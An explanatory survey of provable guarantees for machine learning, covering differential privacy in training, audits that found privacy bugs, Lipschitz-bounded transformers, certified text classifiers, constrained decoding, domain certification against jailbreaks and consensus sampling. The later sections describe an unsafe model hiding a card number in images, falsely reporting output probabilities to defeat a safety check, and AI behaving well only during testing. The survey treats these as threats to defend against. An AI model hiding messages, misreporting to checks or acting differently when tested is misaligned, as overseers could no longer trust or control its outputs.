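Training takes many steps, and their privacy losses accumulate. Adding the loss of 0.016 per step over 10,000 steps gives about 162, which offers no meaningful protection. But the noise makes some steps look as if the example was present and others as if it was absent, so the evidence partly cancels, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues' accountant, which uses this cancellation, gives $\varepsilon\approx1.26$ for 10,000 steps with $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

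This proof requires no assumptions about the smoothness or distribution of the data. But compliance is harder to establish than for the lender's network, because differential privacy is a property of the training program, not of the weights it produces. A private program and a non-private one could produce the same weights, so an inspector can't confirm the guarantee from the weights alone and has to examine how the program sampled, clipped and added noise.

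### Gradient limits from the architecture

Clipping has two drawbacks. It requires a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training computes only the total for the batch. It can also make a training step go in the wrong direction. For example, gradients of 9, −1 and −1 add up to 7, but after clipping at 1 they add up to −1.

Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, instead derive the limit from a network whose layers have bounded Lipschitz constants, like those of the certified image classifiers. Consider a layer that computes $y=Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. For one example, the gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix $g\,x^\top$, and its length is

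$$\|g\,x^\top\|_F=\|g\|\,\|x\|.$$

Suppose that no layer lengthens its input, that the data have length at most $X$, and that the slope of the loss with respect to the network's scores is at most $K$. Ignoring biases, the input to every layer then has length at most $X$. The gradient $g$ that reaches a layer has passed backwards through the later layers, which cannot lengthen it either, so $\|g\|\le K$. Each example's gradient for that layer therefore has length at most $KX$, a bound known before training starts. With $K=X=1$ and four layers, the whole gradient has length at most $\sqrt4=2$.

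The program can then add noise to the ordinary batch gradient without clipping. However, the method restricts the architecture, and the noise must be scaled to a worst-case limit on gradient length, which adds too much noise if real gradients are much shorter. The privacy proof also requires the layers to satisfy their constraints at every training step, whereas for a certified image classifier, only the final weights have to satisfy them.

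### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Sinha and McKenna (2025) described it in the announcement, *VaultGemma*, as the largest open model of its kind. The VaultGemma Team (2025) reported in *VaultGemma*, the technical report, that they trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as Gemma 2, a model trained without differential privacy.

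Its guarantee has $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so neighbouring datasets may differ in one such sequence. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise was only about 0.61 times the clipping norm, so a single step does little to hide a sequence that is in the batch. Most of the protection comes from sampling, because the 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, and each had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch.

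To measure memorisation, the VaultGemma Team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, which differed by at most 10%. They found no matches of either kind for VaultGemma, but found some for every earlier Gemma model.

The cost in ability was large. The table gives scores in percent.

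| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

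More computation can narrow the gap between private and ordinary training. Sinha and McKenna found that the loss depends mainly on the size of the model, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For a fixed amount of computation, private training therefore works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training does. Relaxing $\varepsilon$ brings diminishing returns unless engineers also add data or computation.

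As of late 2026, no larger privately pretrained model appears to have followed VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Private fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a smaller dataset, has been applied to larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. The privacy guarantee for these models covers only the fine-tuning data. Anything a model memorised during ordinary pretraining stays in it, and the VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

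### An audit that refuted a published guarantee

Differential privacy limits how reliably an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data, so an auditor can test a claimed $\varepsilon$ by attempting such an attack. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and tries to tell the two groups apart. If the attack succeeds more often than the claimed $\varepsilon$ permits, the claim is false.

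Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code for backpropagation clipping in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). This method bounds the same two factors as the Lipschitz variant, a layer's input and the gradient that reaches it from later layers, but does so by clipping each one. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.21$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a guarantee about 30 times stronger than the previous best.

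The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.21, the guess would be at most about 1.23 times as likely for a model trained with the image as for one trained without it. After accounting for chance, the auditors concluded with near certainty that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79.

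The error occurred because the training loss was an average over the batch, so each example's gradient was divided by the batch size before the program clipped it rather than after. The code then divided the noise by the batch size too, as if averaging would shrink the clipped gradients again. With a batch size of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the error and began to correct the noise, but the correction makes the model considerably less accurate.

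Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the privacy claim with 99% confidence. Training that many models is feasible for small digit classifiers but not for VaultGemma. A failed attack also doesn't prove the privacy claim, since a different record or a better attack might have succeeded.

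Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, test the code more directly, with a tool that runs a program on two neighbouring datasets using identical random numbers. On the second run, the tool reuses the noisy results of the first, so any remaining difference outside the noise-adding functions means private data has leaked past them. It also checks whether the inputs to those functions differ by more than the program's declared limit. The team found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries.

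One was in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD. Opacus divides by a number calculated from the exact size of the dataset, which itself reveals whether a record is present. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. A similar problem reported more than two years earlier remained unfixed. The tool found no violation in JAX Privacy, though it can miss bugs in code it does not run. Cebere and colleagues also list floating-point rounding, the source of the false robustness certificates, among the known ways to break a privacy guarantee.

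### Shuffled data and the wrong accounting

DP-SGD's proof assumes that each example enters each batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. This makes batches vary in size, while the chips and software for machine learning run fastest with a fixed size. It also requires random access to the data, which is slow for a huge dataset. Most programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling in the analysis. Many later developers did the same.

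Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the difference can be large. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with $\delta=10^{-6}$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ with Poisson sampling | $\varepsilon$ with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

In the first row, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of almost 60,000, while the usual accounting would give a factor of about 7. Shuffling gave almost no benefit there, since ε for data in a fixed, known order is about 10.997.

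Fixed-size batches leak information because an attacker can use the other examples to locate the target. Suppose that every other example contributes −1 to its batch's sum, and that the target contributes 1 if it is present and 0 if a blank record has replaced it. In batches of size $b$, the batch containing the target or its blank replacement adds up to $-b+2$ or $-b+1$, respectively, and every other batch adds up to $-b$. If the noise is small, an attacker can find the batch with the different sum and tell from that sum whether the target is present, so shuffling adds no privacy. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples give no information about which batches the target entered.

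In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked shuffled training runs to measure their privacy leakage, and found it was up to four times the claimed $\varepsilon$. For one image classifier with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, an attack showed at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Most violations required small batches and a strong attacker, such as one who can insert gradients they choose. Some programs also shuffle badly, for example by splitting the data into batches first and shuffling only the order of the batches. In that case, the measured $\varepsilon$ was 1.00 against a claimed 0.1.

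One fix is to make the program sample batches the way the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets. Google used a version of it for VaultGemma, after trying ordinary uniform batches. The program samples each batch at random, then pads it with blank entries or trims it to a fixed size. The blank entries made up less than 2% of the total.

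Another fix is to change the sampling and prove a new theorem for it. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning each example to one batch at random, independently of the other examples. This is about as easy to run as shuffling and gives similar accuracy for the same noise. At practical settings, its privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

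Random allocation generalises the idea by using each example in $k$ randomly chosen steps. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling and notes that tight accounting for ordinary shuffling is still an open problem. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

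### Facts that appear in many records

Even a correct program protects only the unit specified in its definition of privacy. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence, but people want to protect a person or a secret, and either may appear in many sequences. Google's program split long documents across several sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the repeats as separate units.

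The definition still gives some protection to a group of $k$ records. Applying the inequality $k$ times, removing one record each time, multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$ and raises $\delta$ to

$$\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For VaultGemma, two copies of a secret give $\varepsilon=4$, which allows a factor of about 55 in the bound on output probabilities. Seven copies give $\varepsilon=14$, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million, with $\delta\approx0.00002$. With 13 or more copies, $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the inequality provides no guarantee.

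Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is accurate for a secret that is hard to guess, such as a phone number. If a model trained without the sequence would produce the number with a probability of one in a billion, VaultGemma would produce it with a probability of at most about one in 130 million. The description is less accurate for a question with few possible answers, such as whether someone has a certain illness. If the model trained without the sequence would say yes with a probability of 10%, the guarantee allows VaultGemma to say yes with a probability of up to 74%. That is the worst case, and one sequence probably has a far smaller effect.

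When each record belongs to a known user, engineers can make all of one user's data the unit of privacy, as Sinha and McKenna recommend. Text from the web doesn't identify the user each record belongs to. Even if it did, user-level privacy would not hide a secret that many other people had written about.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on data containing 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers), each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then checked whether each model produced a secret when given the text before it. Llama 3.2, fine-tuned without differential privacy, produced 16.4% of the secrets repeated five times, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated twenty times. VaultGemma had been pretrained with differential privacy, but after fine-tuning without it, the model produced 45.8% of the secrets repeated 50 times,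 so private pretraining did not protect data added later.

Clipping without noise delayed the leak for Llama, but the model still leaked every secret repeated 50 times. For Gemma 3, clipping alone made the leak worse. With full DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=5$, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, and sampling ten random continuations per secret also recovered nothing.

For a secret repeated 50 times, the group rule gives $\varepsilon=250$, so the theorem does not explain this result. In practice, the noise gave more protection than the proof guarantees, at least against these attacks. It also made the models much worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers.

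The training rule also treats a useful fact that few documents mention the same way as a secret. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics. An automated checker compared each claim with the real article. For topics in AI, it found support for 32.9% of the claims before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$. Fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=8$ therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy on these topics. The drop from 32.9% to 31.6% may be statistical noise, and further tests indicated that the private models were not simply relying on what they had learned before fine-tuning.

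When the private models had failed to learn facts, they wrote false statements instead of omitting them. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The private models learned a fact only after it recurred several times, and with the strictest privacy budgets they did not learn it even at the highest frequencies the researchers tested.

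## Language models with guarantees built in

Differential privacy limits how much a language model can learn from any one record, but it doesn't restrict what the model writes. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the tokens so far. A separate program called the decoder picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Engineers can constrain the network, as they do for image classifiers, or they can constrain the decoder. Guarantees on the decoder have been applied to much larger models than guarantees on the network, because they hold regardless of what the network has learned.

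### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Almost all language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. Tokens influence each other through an operation called attention. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and it computes the weights by multiplying pairs of vectors. In the simplest case, with one number $x_i$ per token and one trained constant $a$, the new value is

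$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant. With $a=1$ and three tokens whose values are $0$, $s$ and $-s$, the first token, $x_1$, weights all three equally, so its output is 0. The slope of that output in $x_1$ is the variance of the three values plus $1/3$, which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. With $s=100$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 puts nearly all the weight on the second token, and the output rises to almost 100.

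Attention's slope is unbounded because attention multiplies inputs by other inputs, so large inputs make it steep. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, does not cause the problem, since Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, has a similar defect. It divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so its amplification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

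Engineers can keep standard attention and limit the size of its inputs, but the Lipschitz constant then depends on that limit. Kim and colleagues instead compute the attention weights from the squared distance between two vectors. Attention of this kind has a finite constant if the same trained matrix transforms both vectors, though the bound grows with the length of the text. Their Euclidean bound is about 18 times as large for 100,000 tokens as for 1,000. *LipsFormer* (2023) compares only the directions of the vectors, which removes the need for a shared matrix.

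A newer construction makes each layer a small gradient-descent step on a fixed function. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove that such transformers can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class, however many tokens the input has. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

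### Accuracy against the size of the bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much performance a language model with 145 million parameters loses under the constraint. An ordinary transformer layer adds its output to its input, so even a layer with constant 1 can double the constant of the whole model, and twelve such layers could multiply it by 4,096. They therefore used a weighted average of input and output, which keeps the constant at 1. They also removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual. After every training step, they capped how much each weight matrix could amplify its input.

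| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound of the model | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

With a cap of 1, no vector in the network can grow beyond size 1, so the bound on attention stays small. With a higher cap, the vectors can in the worst case grow at every layer, and the bound on attention grows with them. The bounds multiply across layers.

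A bound is useless if it permits every change that could occur. Suppose the two highest next-token scores differ by 5, and each score changes at most $L$ times as much as the input. The top token then stays the same for any input change smaller than $5/(2L)$. This radius is 0.25 for $L=10$ and $2.5\times10^{-264}$ for $L=10^{264}$. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so the second radius covers almost nothing but the original input. Even 0.25 may be too small for text, which changes by whole tokens. This model's input vectors have size at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move its vector by up to 2.

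The true constant of the most accurate constrained model may be far below $10^{264}$. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This measurement covers only one batch, so it does not give an upper bound for all inputs.

The bound of 10 is not strictly guaranteed for the running model either, because the program uses 8-bit arithmetic and power iteration, which can underestimate how much a matrix amplifies its input. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attack only on a small image classifier.

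Tight bounds work on easier text. A transformer with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, kept its constant below 2 and reached a lower loss than a standard baseline, although that baseline may have been poorly tuned. Hu and colleagues kept the constant at 1 in an image network with billions of parameters, but that network has no attention layers.

### Certificates counted in edits

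A natural measure of change in text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is bounded with respect to this distance.

Their network turns each character into a vector, applies a convolution, sums the results over all positions and computes a score for each class. Because its later layers work on vectors rather than characters, the proof uses a distance between sequences of vectors. Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one adds the length of the difference. One edit to the text therefore moves the sequence by at most the largest of these lengths. Each later layer amplifies the distance by at most a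 factor that the program can compute from the weights. Dividing each layer by its factor gives a total constant of at most 1, so each edit changes the margin between class scores by at most 1. A prediction with a margin of 2.7 therefore cannot change within two edits.

The table shows the results for each task, using the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. For one edit, the researchers could also find the exact robust accuracy by trying every possible change.

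| Task | Accuracy on unchanged text | Robust to one edit, exact | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake news, 50 articles only | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

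The certificate misses many robust predictions, but it is fast. A news text can have up to 85,686 variants within one edit, and checking them took 29 seconds on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the certificate. The constraint also lowers accuracy a lot. On the film-review sentences, a similar network without it reached 89.0% validation accuracy, but its Lipschitz constant was about 2,850 and none of its predictions could be certified.

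The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. One edit turns "not worth seeing" into "now worth seeing", so a classifier with a one-edit certificate for the first phrase must give the second the same label. Short texts are harder to certify, probably because one character matters more in them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with a single convolutional layer. Their proof does not extend to transformers, both because of the problem with attention and because a transformer usually receives tokens that combine several characters. One edit can change how a word is split into tokens, and nobody had a Lipschitz bound for that step.

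Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the classifier as a black box. *AdaptDel* (2025) randomly deletes parts of the text and derives a certificate that also covers insertions and replacements. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a large language model's classification will not change when a limited number of words are replaced. *WARP* (2026) instead repairs a transformer after training. It corrects the model's answers on chosen examples and proves a guarantee within a radius around each one, but that radius measures changes to the network's internal vectors, not edits to the text.

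All these certificates apply to classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. A model that writes paragraphs has no single label to keep stable, so guarantees for generated text usually come from constraining the decoder.

### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

Software that uses a model's output often needs it in a fixed format, such as a record with named fields. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format. At each step, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It allows the text to end only when it is complete. Every finished output is therefore valid, regardless of the network's weights or the prompt. Compliance still depends on the decoder's code being correct and on the model finishing before it reaches a length limit.

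The guarantee does not cover meaning. A grammar can require a medicine's dose to be a whole number of milligrams, but both 50 and 5,000 meet that requirement. A stricter grammar could cap the number, but someone would have to know the right cap for each patient.

Enforcing the format can change the answer. Suppose a grammar allows only "approved" and "not approved". The model starts with "not" with probability 0.9 and "approved" with probability 0.1. After "not", it would continue with "enough information" 99% of the time and "approved" 1% of the time. The decoder blocks "enough information", so it outputs "not approved" 90% of the time. Yet the model's probability for "not approved" is only $0.9\times0.01=0.009$, against 0.1 for "approved". Choosing between the two complete answers in proportion to those probabilities would give "approved" 92% of the time.

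Software can guarantee the content of a language model's output, as well as its form, when it can calculate whether that content is right. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini and the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 proposed physical designs, and a separate engine decided whether each design met its goal. When the language model could supply the quantity that the engine certified, the engine wrongly approved one of 25 impossible goals for each model. When the engine derived that quantity from fixed inputs, it approved none.

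The choice of language model affected only how often the system succeeded. The engine certified designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals with Gemini and 33 with Llama. The method needs a goal that a formula can express and a formula that describes the real object correctly. These requirements rule out most of what people ask language models to write.

### Keeping a model on its topic

A company may want its health chatbot to answer only health questions, even when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the probability of any given off-topic answer that holds for every possible prompt.

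Their method, VALID, uses a large model $L$ and a much smaller guide model $G$ trained only on text from the intended domain. The large model proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. The guide computes its own probability for the answer without seeing the prompt, and the decoder accepts the answer if

$$L(y\mid x)\ \le\ 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. After $T$ rejections, the system declines to answer. The combined system $M$ then satisfies

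$$M(y\mid x)\ \le\ 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

In one attempt, the system returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, because the large model proposes any $y$ that passes the test with at most that probability, and the system does not return a $y$ that fails. Making $T$ attempts multiplies the probability by at most $T$. The bound does not depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can exceed it.

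Suppose $k=5$, $T=1$ and there are two answers of 20 tokens each, one about health and one about tax fraud. The large model gives both an average probability of 1/4 per token. The guide gives an average of 1/16 per token to the health answer and 1/1,024 to the tax fraud answer.

| | Health answer | Tax-fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-40}$ |
| Guide's probability | $2^{-80}$ | $2^{-200}$ |
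| Ratio (must be at most $2^{100}$) | $2^{40}$, accepted | $2^{160}$, rejected |
| Bound over all prompts | $2^{20}$, no restriction | $2^{-100}$, about $8\times10^{-31}$ |

Another prompt could get the tax-fraud answer past the test only by lowering the large model's probability of writing it to at most $2^{-100}$, so the attacker would almost never get the answer.

The main experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters trained on medical questions. The researchers set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers. The bound was then below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic test answers. They also tested the system on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, counting a question as correct only if the large model answered it correctly and the decoder accepted the reference answer. Accuracy was 73.4%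 without a certificate, 66.7% when every off-topic test answer had a bound of at most $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% when that limit was $10^{-10}$.

The bound applies to each answer separately, while a company cares about the total probability of all off-topic answers. If there are a trillion ways to word a forbidden answer and each has a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can list every forbidden answer to compute the sum, so they report the worst bound among a finite set of test answers.

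The guide's assessment also depends more on vocabulary and style than on meaning. Emde and colleagues expect that it often could not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it would accept dangerous medical advice written in ordinary medical language. And because the guide does not receive the prompt as input, it would accept "Once a year" as a reply from a tax chatbot even if the user had asked how often to shower.

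A guardrail model, trained to recognise unsafe text, can take more of the meaning into account. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses one to steer the decoder and computes an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output for a particular configuration. That limit holds with high probability under statistical assumptions, whereas VALID's inequality holds for any pair of models.

### Combining models when some may be unsafe

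A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary picture, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that are provably hard to detect by inspecting the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output. A picture with a hidden message is much more likely to come from the model that hid it than from the others.

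The operator chooses the number of models $k$, the number $s$ of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round, the program picks a model at random and draws an output $y$ from it. All $k$ models then compute their probability of producing $y$. The program accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

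and abstains if it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds.

For example, suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models give an output the probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the program accepts it with probability $0.015/0.02=75\%$. Suppose instead that the unsafe model produces a certain harmful output half the time, while the safe models each produce it with probability $10^{-9}$. Sampling from a model picked at random would return this output about one time in six. When the output comes up in consensus sampling, the program accepts it about six times in a billion, so the chance of returning it in a given round is $10^{-9}$.

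The theorem covers any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, and nobody has to specify the set. If $p_{(1)}(U)\le p_{(2)}(U)\le\dots$ are the models' risks of producing something in $U$, in increasing order, then the combined risk satisfies

$$q(U)\ \le\ R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U).$$

The proof starts with the chance of drawing $y$, which is the average of the $k$ models' probabilities for $y$. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting $y$ gives the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities for $y$, which cannot exceed the average over the $s$ safest models. Summing this over $U$ and over $R$ rounds gives the bound.

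The theorem is useful only if at least $s$ models are safe for the given prompt. This is more plausible for backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models. It is less plausible for jailbreaks, since some work on many companies' models, and if every model gives harmful instructions, the combination will too.

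The operator must also compute the probabilities from the models' weights. If an outside supplier runs the unsafe model, the supplier can return a harmful output and report a tiny probability for it. The acceptance ratio would then be close to 1, and the guarantee would fail.

Safe models must also overlap, or the program will nearly always abstain. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any of them gives that output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 1.5% for 40. But two models whose overlap is 0.9 at each token can have an overlap of only $0.9^{200}\approx7\times10^{-10}$ over 200 tokens. Getting an answer could take billions of rounds, and the risk bound would grow by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary language models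 may overlap very little on long answers. The method suits short answers better, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

Their image experiment avoided this difficulty because both safe sources drew pictures from the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, and so overlapped completely. The unsafe source used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm by recording the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and using them to identify models that are unsafe for a task.

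The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that an answer can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a secret, or about 2.3 bits for $R=4$ rounds. The theorem therefore does not rule out leaking the experiment's entire 67-bit card number over 29 answers. An assistant could also spread a harmful plan over many replies, none of which belongs to any set of unsafe outputs.

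## Proposals for advanced AI that is safe by design

The guarantees for language models apply to one answer at a time and cover its format, its topic or the chance that it is unsafe. Some researchers want to guarantee the behaviour of a whole AI system, including one more capable than people. They worry that such a system could pursue goals nobody intended, and that tests could miss this if it behaved well only during testing. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would require a proof before a system's output can affect the world. Another, Scientist AI, would restrict the kind of system engineers train.

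### A proof before every action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

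One example is an AI that screens and designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The specification rules out any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier checks whether each sequence's risk is below a set limit.

Some properties can be proved without a world model because they concern only inputs and outputs. For example, the lender's score is monotone whatever the borrowers are like. Proving that a system obeys a rule against harming people requires a world model, because harm happens outside the computer.

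Dalrymple and colleagues mostly propose checking the AI after it is built. They leave open how engineers build it, so it can be an ordinary network that nobody understands. One exception is correct-by-construction synthesis, in which software builds a program or plan from the specification using a method that guarantees the result satisfies it.

The gate between the AI and the world also provides a guarantee by design. If it releases only outputs with a proof, every released output has one, whatever the AI has learned, just as a grammar-constrained decoder guarantees valid text. For those outputs to comply with the specification, the verifier must be sound and the AI must be unable to bypass it. The guarantee also assumes that the world model is accurate and that the specification captures what people want.

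Small errors in the world model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A plan proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

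### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe an agent as having intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but very little ability to act and no goals. It would only estimate the probabilities of statements, so it could not choose an output for its effects. People could use it for research, to help build safer AI, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues add that each of the three properties is a matter of degree.

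*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into requirements on training, one of which is that the data must separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the predictor estimates separately whether the product is safe.

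This separation should make the predictor less likely to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Bengio founded LawZero to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about bad behaviour are more likely to behave badly. LawZero expects the separation to prevent this.

The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. Training can penalise a forecast for differing from what the evidence supports, but not for leading to an unwelcome outcome. This rules out rewarding answers because users like them. Developers also could not choose between versions of the predictor by the accuracy of their forecasts after release, because a version could score well by making its own forecasts come true.

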